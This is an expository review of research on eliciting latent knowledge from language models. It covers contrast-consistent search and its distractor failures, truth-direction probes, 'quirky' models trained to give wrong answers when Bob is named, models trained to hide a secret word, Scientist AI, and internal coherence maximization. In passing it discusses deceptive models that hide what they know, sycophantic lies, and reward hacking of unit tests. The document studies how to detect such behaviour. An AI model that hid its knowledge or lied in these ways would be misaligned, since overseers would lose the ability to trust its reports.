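The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find one or that a linear probe could express it. A probe can read only what the activations already represent in a suitable form, and there is little reason to expect a language model's activations to represent whether a question has an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues make this point themselves. Which probe training finds depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that lead it towards one solution among many with the same loss. These biases could depend on the prompt, the model and the optimization algorithm. The researchers knew of no good argument that the biases favour truth, so they ran experiments to see what the method finds.

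### Random words and Alice's opinions

Their main tests used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and a set of film reviews that Burns and colleagues had also used. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative. For each method, they fitted 50 probes that differed only in their random starting point.

In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS and the other label-free methods had classified the reviews well without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to perfectly separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

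Real datasets don't have the names of fruit added to their text, so the second experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and stated her verdict on the review, which Farquhar and colleagues had chosen at random. The label-free probes then predicted Alice's verdict instead of whether the review was positive. Her verdict had less effect on probes of a model further trained to follow instructions, but the same pattern appeared once the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's verdict, rather than a representation of her beliefs.

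The third experiment removed that possibility by never stating an opinion on the text in question. The task was to identify a text's topic. In the worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, and the prompt included the explanation that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gets companies wrong. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on every other topic. Other label-free methods mostly gave the right topic for companies too.

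This third result is the weakest of the three but the most worrying for alignment. The affected probes had picked up a feature much like the human simulator in ARC's vault example. It agrees with the truth on most questions but differs from it where a particular person would be wrong. Probes that matched Alice's views differed from those that didn't only in their random starting values.

### Why the most prominent feature wins

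"Banana" misleads a method that compares two versions of the same prompt, even though the word appears in both. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens because models represent combinations of features as well as single ones, so the word at the end can change how the "positive" and "negative" versions differ.

Suppose that along some direction in the activations the two versions differ by 3 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by 1 when it ends in "Shed". Normalization subtracts the average difference over the dataset, which is 2, leaving +1 for the banana prompts and −1 for the shed prompts. This pattern satisfies the loss just as truth would, because the two versions of each prompt take opposite values and the sign varies from review to review.

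A simpler method than CCS makes the same mistakes. It takes the difference between the normalized activations for the two versions of each question, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (their first principal component), and sorts the questions by which side of zero they fall on. In the 2022 experiments this method reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Scott Emmons with noticing that it is 97 to 98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of CCS's accuracy and the specially designed loss adds very little.

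Some algebra in Laurito and colleagues' paper shows why the two methods agree. Let X and Y be the values of the yes version and the no version along some direction. Normalization makes each average zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E means the average over all the questions. The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. Looking for the direction of greatest variance therefore already rewards both of the things that the CCS loss rewards.

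Salience best explains why CCS succeeds in some cases and fails in others. After normalization removes the difference between yes and no, CCS finds whatever still differs most between the two versions of a question. In many of the datasets Burns and colleagues used, that was whether the answer was correct. If a researcher adds an irrelevant word such as "banana" to the questions, CCS may detect that word instead.

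Laurito and colleagues tried to repair this by normalizing within clusters. They average the activations of the two versions of each prompt and group prompts whose averages are similar, which separates the banana prompts from the shed prompts. Truth takes opposite values in the two versions and largely cancels out of the average, so the grouping should leave it alone. They then normalize each cluster separately. In the example above, this subtracts 3 from the banana prompts and 1 from the shed prompts and leaves 0 in both, so nothing remains to distract the probe. These are their results on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

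| Distraction | Label-free method | Accuracy with usual normalization | Accuracy with cluster normalization | Accuracy of a labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | First principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | First principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

That is a real improvement, but it still falls well short of the labelled probe. Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's stated opinion distracted their models less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and they could not reproduce the implied-opinion experiment on any of the three models they tried. Salience evidently misleads the method much more in some models than in others.

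Laurito and colleagues make clear that cluster normalization doesn't address the problem of simulated knowledge. They gave Mistral-7B a set of claims, many of them based on common misconceptions. One version of the prompt presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who had instructions to avoid popular myths. CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with the professor prompt. With cluster normalization, the figures were 65% and 76%. If the probe were reading the model's own knowledge, mentioning a professor should make no difference.

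Cluster normalization fails here because it removes only features that have the same value in both versions of a question. What a professor would say has opposite values in the two versions, as truth does, so it cancels out of the average and is not removed. For the question about the new compound, cluster normalization could remove distractions in the wording but not a well-informed person's guess that the compound is safe.

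### Whether simplicity matters more than labels

Christiano's reply to Burns held that how simply a model represents truth matters more than whether a method uses labels. The argument depends on the way developers usually train a probe on labels. They regularize it, which means that they penalize complexity as well as error:

score to minimize = errors on the labels + λ × complexity of the probe

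The number λ sets how heavily complexity counts. An honest probe and a human simulator fit correct labels equally well, so the complexity term determines which scores better. If the model represents truth as a single direction, but predicting what people would conclude takes a long extra computation, the honest probe scores better because it is simpler.

The banana experiments are a fair test of Christiano's view, and their results are mixed. On the prompts with random words, the labelled probe in Laurito and colleagues' experiment was right 94% of the time and CCS 53%. Both were linear probes on the same model's activations, so truth had a simple representation that the label-free method missed. Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem without adding a distraction. On one model, the label-free methods did no better than chance at sorting texts by topic, although a labelled probe could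 do it. Christiano was right that adding labels can help, but the two kinds of method don't rely on quite the same condition, because a label-free search needs truth to be prominent as well as simple to represent.

In these experiments, the labels ruled out the banana because people can judge film reviews, and their judgements disagree with the banana half of the time. Labels can't rule out an alternative that agrees with the truth on every question people can label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a case of this, in which researchers fit a truth probe to data where the model complies with its instructions. Such data can't distinguish the truth from the answer that the instructions prescribe. Testing the probe on more data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem, and only cases where the two differ can show which one the probe measures. A human simulator's answers differ from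 the truth where people are wrong or don't know the answer.

Burns granted that many label-free methods, including clustering, need the model to represent truth simply. But he hoped to add conditions until only truth met them all. For example, consistency under "and" would eliminate the banana feature, since the word at the end of a joined statement has nothing to do with the words at the ends of its parts. Burns also suggested using questions that no person can answer. On these questions, a feature for what people would say should stay near 50%, while a feature for what the model has concluded could be confidently true or false.

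Farquhar and colleagues doubted that further consistency conditions would be enough. A sensible person's opinions also obey the laws of logic, at least roughly, so logical conditions can rule out arbitrary features, such as whether a text contains the word "banana", but not other people's views. They expected a capable model to represent many such views, while Burns expected only a few.

The suggestion about unanswerable questions is more promising, because it uses something other than logic to separate the model's conclusions from people's. But somebody has to pick out questions beyond human ability, so the method again depends on the distinction between human-level and superhuman tasks. That may be tolerable, since it is much easier to know that nobody can answer a question than to know the answer. A harder problem is that people don't always suspend judgement when they should. If a toxicologist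 would confidently call the new compound safe because similar ones were, the feature for what people would say won't stay near 50%.

### Whether a truth direction carries over

If simplicity matters as much as Christiano thought, it is worth measuring directly. Researchers have mostly measured it with probes trained on labelled data, because these show what a linear probe can find under favourable conditions.

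In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions in models' activations that separate true from false statements and carry over from one dataset to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how much of this could be due to wording by training a classifier only on the statements' words. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish-to-English translations, this classifier scored 0.49, about chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes, on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, both scored 0.97, so their accuracy didn't come from patterns of words.

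The probes did worse when trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The wording classifier got every answer wrong, presumably because the words that mark a true statement of one kind mark a false statement of the other. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so it had apparently learned much the same reversed pattern. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.55, which is much better but still close to guessing.

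Probes trained on one kind of task often fail on another. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct (*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, 2025). The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed between those and biology or mathematics. The probe directions for most pairs of tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Azizian and colleagues also could not match a task's own probe by combining the directions for the other six tasks.

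Failed transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists, however. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. They measured probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a 70-billion-parameter model, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer for one the user prefers. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them.

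So a general direction existed, but finding it took labels from every domain, including the lies. This is a problem for training a probe on questions people can judge and using it on questions they can't, because the domain that matters most would have no labels. Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on factual and other ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophancy less well after the base model was trained into a chat assistant, with the score falling from 0.74 to 0.62. When they pushed the model's activations along the general direction, its preference for correct answers weakened slightly, whereas pushing along directions specific to one domain strengthened it. A probe may therefore be able to read the general direction even if the model makes little use of it.

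Some of the failures may come from how researchers probe the models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the model they studied most closely, early-layer probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" got negated statements almost exactly backwards, while middle-layer probes classified them correctly. Probes trained on simple arithmetic carried over better to facts when the prompt asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of just presenting it. More capable models may also do better, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that they represent truth more consistently across negation. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes in that paper carried over well to simple logical variations of a statement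 and less well to question-answering datasets.

Differences in difficulty are harder to overcome. Poulis and colleagues made their statements harder by adding steps, while using only facts the models know. An easy statement might be "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, and a harder one would list five. A probe trained on the two-city statements scored 0.57 on the five-city ones, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained a good deal of information about which five-city statements were true, but the two-city probe missed most of it. In arithmetic, too, probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two and worse again on three. Even probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

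The models were small and judged each statement without writing out any reasoning, and the harder statements were also longer, which might account for some of the drop. Even so, the result is worse than in the easy-to-hard experiments of the previous section, where a few easy examples in the prompt gave a language model most of the benefit of hard ones. A direction that works for facts the model can recall may not work for conclusions it has to compute. The model would have to compute any prediction about the new compound, in far more steps than it takes to count five cities.

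A developer can fit a label-free method directly to hard questions, so it doesn't need to carry a direction over from easy ones. But truth would then have to be prominent in the activations for the hard questions. When Poulis and colleagues plotted the activations for the five-city statements, using the direction that best separated true from false, the two groups were almost indistinguishable, so a search for the most prominent feature would probably find something other than truth.

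## What human-written training text puts inside a language model

Whether truth is prominent in a model's activations depends partly on whether representing it helped the model during training. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, a base model's loss is

loss = −log P(the token that actually comes next)

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right.

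### Why predicting text means tracking the writer

A toxicologist and a salesman answer the same question differently, so good predictions depend on who is writing. An ideal predictor would weigh up the possible writers:

P(next token | text) = sum over writers of P(writer | text) × P(next token | writer, text)

Suppose pages of medical questions and answers come from two equally common kinds of writer, careful ones who get 95% of answers right and careless ones who get 60% right. The first answer on a page is right with probability (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775. After three right answers, the odds that the writer is careful are 0.95³ to 0.60³, or about 4 to 1, and the probability that the next answer is right rises to 0.88. A model can make this adjustment only if it represents the three answers as right, so training a model to predict text rewards it for representing truth.

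But "right" here need only mean what careful writers call right. This distinction doesn't matter for the medicine leaflet, but careful writers might all say that the new compound is probably safe because similar ones were. A model that had worked out otherwise would predict their answers worse if it relied on its own conclusion. One commenter on Burns's post suggested that a model might therefore represent what generally accurate authors would say, including their shared errors, and not need a separate feature for the truth.

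Burns thought this was probably right in many settings, but not all. Some text records things its writers could not have predicted. A news story reports what happened, and the results section of a paper reports what an experiment found. A model that understood livers better than the experimenters did would have a lower loss on the sentence reporting whether a compound caused liver damage. Burns imagined a model that had learned to predict news articles from their publication dates, and expected that a large enough one would come to understand the world better than people do.

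### Burns's worries and hypotheses

Burns had three worries about using contrast-consistent search (CCS) on a much stronger model. One was that the method was still unreliable, which he expected further work to fix. He was more concerned that the model's superhuman knowledge might have no connection to language, and that the search might find what a person would say instead of the model's own conclusion.

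Burns compared language models to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. MuZero has concepts that let it play better than any person, but nothing in its training required it to represent whether an English sentence about a position is true. A language model could likewise contain knowledge about chemistry without ever computing whether "this compound damages the liver" is true.

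Burns argued that this might not happen, using the example of a model given a list of questions that nobody else can answer, each followed by the true answer. If the model knows the answer to the next question, a good prediction is that the list will continue with another true answer. To predict this, the model has to represent that the answers so far were true. Burns estimated a 75 to 80% chance that a future model would represent the truth of such statements, or would do so after an easy change to its prompt or training.

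Christiano also thought this more likely than not, at least for some time past human level. But he thought the argument left out the hard question of whether the truth would be simpler to decode than whatever answer gives the lowest loss. He saw no clear reason why a model would have a very simple representation of claims about things people don't understand.

For the worry about finding human opinion, Burns had a plan that rests on four hypotheses.

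1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Tracking whether a statement is true, or whether people would call it true, often helps to predict text. Tracking whether Bill Gates in particular would call it true seldom does.
2. A label-free search can list these features. After finding one, it looks for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
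3. One feature on the list is what the model itself has concluded.
4. A little more information, which need not come from human labels, is enough to pick that feature out.

Choosing one of n features takes log₂(n) bits of information. Burns usually imagined needing one to three bits, enough to choose among two to eight features. He thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024 features, would probably not be very different.

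One of the features might represent what a misaligned AI system would say, and Burns sketched a way to recognise it. Such a system lies exactly where its answers differ from the model's honest conclusions. If simulating a liar involves keeping track of the lies, the activations behind the lying feature should be better than those behind the honest feature at predicting where the two features' answers differ. A developer could measure that without knowing which answers are true.

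### The test on questions nobody can answer

The last bit could come from the questions beyond human ability that Burns suggested using. Suppose a search has found features A and B, and a developer applies both to four compounds unlike any people have tested.

| | Compound 1 | Compound 2 | Compound 3 | Compound 4 | Average distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
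| Feature B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

People don't know whether these compounds are harmful, so the human-opinion feature should indicate uncertainty. Feature A does, so the developer would conclude that feature B represents what the model believes. Choosing between the two features takes one bit of information and doesn't require anyone to know which compounds are harmful.

When a commenter raised the problem of confident human error, Burns replied that the developer can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work. It is a good reply, because the test needs only some questions of this kind. Once the developer has identified feature B, they can also use it on questions where people are confidently wrong.

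The reply assumes that the model represents human opinion as uncertain whenever people are unsure. But the model learned about opinion from what people wrote, and people with no view on a question are less likely to write about it, so text about open questions may come mostly from people who think they know the answer. The test also fails if the model hasn't learned the answers, since both features would then stay near 0.5. And the test selects the feature on the list whose values are furthest from 0.5, so if one of the features represents a dogmatist's views, the test will pick that one.

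Another commenter suggested comparing how consistent the features are. A feature that counts "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also count "Q" as true. A better reasoner should break this rule less often, so the model's own conclusions might be more consistent than its representation of human opinion. This comparison would help even if people were confident in their opinions, but only if the model does more to keep its own conclusions consistent.

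Both tests assume that the model isn't hiding anything, as Burns said explicitly. A commenter worried that a deceptive model might perform at a superhuman level in training and later represent only what a person would believe.

### How many truth-like features there are

The plan needs a short list, and some readers thought the list would be enormous. One commenter constructed an example in which a model with d-dimensional activations has 2^d truth-like directions. It works as follows for d = 3.

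Suppose a model represents "cats are mammals" as (1, 0, 0), "Paris is in Spain" as (0, 1, 0) and "gold is denser than water" as (0, 0, 1), and represents each statement's negation by the same numbers with a minus sign. A probe multiplies these activations by a direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. The direction (1, −1, 1) correctly gives +1 for the statements about cats and gold and −1 for the one about Paris. The direction (1, 1, −1) gets Paris and gold wrong, but it is still truth-like because it gives opposite values to every statement and its negation. The same is true of all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 directions made of 1s and −1s.

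The commenter doubted that real networks store facts this way. But a network might well store groups of facts, such as those Democrats believe and Republicans don't, and every combination of groups would give another truth-like direction. A few hundred groups would give 2 to the power of a few hundred combinations.

Another commenter replied that a network can't hold that many features, because their number can grow at most in proportion to the number of parameters. Each layer's weight matrices have on the order of d² parameters, and the best number of layers grows roughly with log(d), so the limit is on the order of d² log(d). This commenter used "feature" to mean something a network computes and uses, whereas the construction counted every direction that satisfies the CCS loss. The construction's count is the relevant one for CCS, because the search can return any direction with a low loss.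 The commenter who proposed the construction agreed that restricting the search to features the network really uses might help, but didn't know how to state that condition.

A blogger who reviewed the 2022 paper gave a third estimate. Because language models are good at role-play, the blogger expected hundreds of truth-like features, such as the views of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman liberal. The estimates look closer together when converted into bits. The table uses d = 4,096, a common size, and ignores constant factors.

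| Estimate | Number of features | Bits needed to choose one |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's usual guess | 2 to 8 | 1 to 3 |
| Ideological viewpoints, taking 300 as an example | 300 | About 8 |
| Features limited by the number of parameters | About 200 million | About 28 |
| All directions in the construction | 2^4096 | 4,096 |

Burns was prepared to accept ten bits, which is enough to single out one viewpoint among hundreds. Even 4,096 bits might not be hopeless, since a labelled question can supply up to one bit and developers have many thousands of such questions. The commenter with the largest count also thought thousands of bits could rescue the approach.

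The source of the bits matters more. Labels can't separate the truth from the best-informed human opinion, so at least one bit has to come from somewhere else, such as the confidence test. The plan depends on that bit no matter how short the list is.

The commenter who gave the construction also proposed a way to avoid choosing. A developer checking an action would search for any prominent, consistent feature that separates it from actions that are obviously fine, and treat the action as bad if there is one. If one such feature is the model's own conclusion that the action is bad, the check will catch the action even if people would approve of it. But the check also rejects actions that the model correctly concludes are fine and people would mistakenly condemn. For the new compound, a developer would accept "safe" only if the model's conclusion and the human view both supported it. This gives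 up some of the benefit of superhuman knowledge but could still help prevent harm.

### Models that err when a name appears

Researchers can't easily test any of this on knowledge that people lack, but they can train a model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, making 96 models in all. These models learn to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. (This is not the Alice whose opinions misled the probes in the earlier film-review experiments.) On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 14 = 49.

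In their main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, where a developer could check the answers, and applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the model's output was wrong by design. They scored the probes by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best of the probes trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, which recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. When only the name changed, the best method recovered 89%.

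Training a model to give Bob's answers did not remove its knowledge of the right ones. A probe trained on correct labels could recover the right answers from the activations in Bob's prompts almost as well as in Alice's (0.862 against 0.867). Results varied by subject, with the best method recovering 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions.

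Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, judging this only on the kind of questions they had trained the probe on.

Label-free methods did worse when Mallen and colleagues fitted them to Bob's hard questions as well as Alice's easy ones, even though being able to use the hard questions should be an advantage. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions and 15% when fitted to all the questions. For the simpler method that uses the first principal component, the figures were 54% and 36%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that these methods did not benefit directly from being unsupervised. They still saw value in label-free probes, which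 rarely switched to tracking Bob's answers and usually did well on Bob's hard questions if they did well on Alice's easy ones. Probes trained with labels were better on average but less predictable.

The wording of the prompts also affected how well CCS worked. On one model, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template, but none of it when the templates varied in style. When each varied prompt ended with a question about whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52%.

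These experiments are encouraging evidence that the truth can be separated from what one speaker would say, but weaker evidence that it can be separated from what people in general would say. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that the models learned late and only in connection with his name, whereas human misconceptions appear throughout the training text. The models also knew the right answers because people had written them down.

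Later researchers have studied models that keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but they could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal computation. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows. The secret-word test goes beyond quirky models in that the model had to infer what it was hiding, but the researchers still knew the word.

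### Whether human text limits what a model can know

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that the training objective does not limit a model to what the people who wrote its training text knew, so the model could have superhuman knowledge. Someone writing a list of products and their prime factors can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. If the product comes first on the page, a model has to factor 8,633 to predict what follows, which is harder than multiplying. Similarly, a person can spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting exactly which mistake someone will make takes a detailed understanding of that person.

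Commenters accepted that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but several thought Yudkowsky's reasoning was flawed, because the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to how close a real network will get to it. Yudkowsky did not claim that GPT could factor large numbers. Yudkowsky also called the prediction task harder than "being an actual human", and critics pointed out that people don't reach the limit of their own tasks either. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors too, of their next sensory input, so calling a system a predictor leaves open how it thinks.

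Language models overtook people at predicting text long ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% right on the same dataset. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses stayed close to the average.

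Part of this advantage has little to do with understanding. The gap narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words, perhaps because people aren't used to guessing fragments. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may do well because they store more general knowledge than people, and that a good predictor may still plan badly. So the experiment shows that a model trained on human text can exceed human ability at predicting text, but the same may not hold for the tasks that the text describes.

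Chess allows a cleaner comparison because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in Lichess games between players rated below a fixed limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models reached a rating of about 1500, even though nothing in their training rewarded winning.

They did this by in effect taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues showed that a perfect predictor of k players learns the average of their choices. If it picks moves at random in those proportions, its expected score is the average of their scores:

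score of model = (score of player 1 + … + score of player k) / k

An average of players' scores can't exceed the best player's score. But a developer can lower the model's temperature, which makes it choose its most probable move more often. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split equally among ten bad moves. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at normal temperature and almost every time at a temperature near zero.

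Voting helps only if players make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall for the same trap, the model at low temperature will fall for it every time. The chess model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to less diverse training data.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended this work to factual knowledge. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that the model could not have learned the answers in earlier training, and had simulated experts write about it. They distinguished three ways a model can outperform its sources.

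- Denoising. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, by the same kind of voting as in chess.
- Selection. Experts often share misconceptions outside their own field, which makes voting unreliable. A model can still learn the right answers if experts write mostly about what they know. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.
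- Generalization. Some questions required combining two facts that no single expert knew. The model answered 34% of these, compared with 20% for a simple baseline, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step.

This suggests what a language model might be able to infer about the new compound. If one paper describes how a molecule breaks down and another describes what the product does to liver cells, the model could combine them into a conclusion nobody has written. But voting would reinforce an assumption that all toxicologists share, and selection wouldn't help if no group of writers knew better. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

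Experiments with unpublished results come closer to knowledge that people lack. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a different result. People and models had to choose the real one. A model's choice was the version whose text was more predictable to it. The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%. Counting only the answers from people in the top 20% for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%.

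The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the description of the methods and background. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. The models also had trouble with different items than people did. The correlation between model and human difficulty was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models.

This is evidence for Burns's point about text that records outcomes. The models only judged which text was more likely, yet they did better than experts at telling what the experiments had found. Base models also did better than versions trained further for conversation. Burns set aside a base model's output because it predicts what people would write. These results complicate that reason, because people also write down results they did not expect, and predicting that text means predicting the results.

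It is less clear what kind of knowledge the models used. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that also excelled at this test after training on text with its order reversed, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. A model could score well by learning what published findings tend to look like, without working out how a particular brain circuit behaves.

More recent work suggests that knowledge from training can also get in the way. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence* (2026) tested AI agents by giving them scientific data to analyse and then changing the evidence. The agents often kept their original answers. Agents using Claude averaged 95% accuracy by the usual measure, but only 41% by one that requires answers to rest on the evidence supplied. The agents responded more to reversed evidence when the gene names were hidden. They could apparently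 analyse the data, but what they already knew about the named genes overrode it. An agent studying the new compound might see signs of liver damage and still report the usual view of similar compounds.

### Scientist AI and the difference between statements and facts

The methods discussed so far train a model on human text and then try to separate truth from opinion inside it. A proposal called Scientist AI would build this separation into training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a system that models the world, not just human language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more formal version.

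Before training, the system would convert measurements, proofs and the results of running programs into facts, and nearly everything else into records of what was said, with the source and date. For example, "The compound is safe" in a toxicologist's article would become "this toxicologist wrote that the compound is safe", which is true even if the toxicologist is wrong.

The system would then treat the compound's safety as a hidden fact and use all the evidence to estimate the probability that the compound is safe. Whenever a source makes a claim, the system must include among the possible explanations that the source made the claim because it is true. Other explanations might be that the writer copied someone else or wanted to sell the compound.

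An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from predicting text. Suppose the compound is as likely to be safe as harmful before anyone comments. If it is safe, a toxicologist will call it safe 95% of the time. If it is harmful, a toxicologist will still call it safe 90% of the time, because similar compounds were safe. Three toxicologists independently call it safe.

- Each statement multiplies the odds that the compound is safe by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. After three statements the odds are 1.18 to 1, a probability of 54%.
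- The probability that a fourth toxicologist will call it safe is 0.54 × 0.95 + 0.46 × 0.90, or about 93%.
- Suppose a laboratory measurement is nine times as likely if the compound is harmful. It divides the odds by nine, and the probability that the compound is safe falls to about 12%.

Training a model to predict text favors representing the 93%, while Scientist AI should report the 54%, or the 12% once the measurement is available. The system treats the hidden fact and what an expert would say about it as separate questions, so a user could ask either. Bengio and colleagues also want to keep the system from acquiring goals, so its training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

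The calculation depends on knowing that toxicologists call harmful compounds safe 90% of the time. The system would have to learn this from compounds whose effects somebody eventually measured. If experts are less reliable on harder questions, a system that estimates their reliability from easier ones will overestimate it. The answer would then depend again on the difference between questions people can settle and questions they can't.

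The hidden facts raise a similar problem. Calling a variable "the compound is safe" doesn't ensure that it represents that. A variable that really means "toxicologists accept that the compound is safe" would explain their articles at least as well. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a variable's meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence, not from wording alone. They expect variables to represent what is true rather than what people accept, because one fact can explain many statements from different sources, and because language lets the system apply this distinction to subjects where it has few direct observations. They describe both reasons as premises that still need empirical testing.

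Shared misconceptions are the hard case for this argument, because a single misconception can also explain many statements from different sources. But it fails to explain measurements, so a system with enough measurements of livers could distinguish the misconception from the truth. The system might not be able to do this for subjects where almost all the evidence is what people have said.

Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The system must express its reasoning in statements and keep their probabilities consistent, which should expose much of what it knows. But its network might still hold knowledge that it can't put into words. The paper also states what the conversion of sources must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. The conversion is difficult because a person or program has to decide which sentences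 in a scientific paper report measurements and which report the scientists' interpretations.

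## Labelling data by a model's own coherence

Scientist AI would need a new kind of training, whereas internal coherence maximization (ICM) has an ordinary base model label a dataset without any answers from people. The difficulty is choosing which set of labels to trust. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM and proposed choosing the set that is most coherent according to the model. The team, mostly at Anthropic, included Collin Burns and Jan Leike.

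ICM relies on few-shot prompting, which puts labelled examples before a question. A base model tends to continue the pattern in the examples. If all the labels follow one rule that the model has already learned, the model can predict each label from the others.

### Scoring a set of labels

ICM gives each possible set of labels D a score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D), which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability, is the sum over all the examples of log P(this label | this question and all the other labelled examples). I(D) is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. They started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

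People supply the rules for what counts as a contradiction. For example, two solutions to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
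4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can statements 3 and 4. The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works when α is 50.

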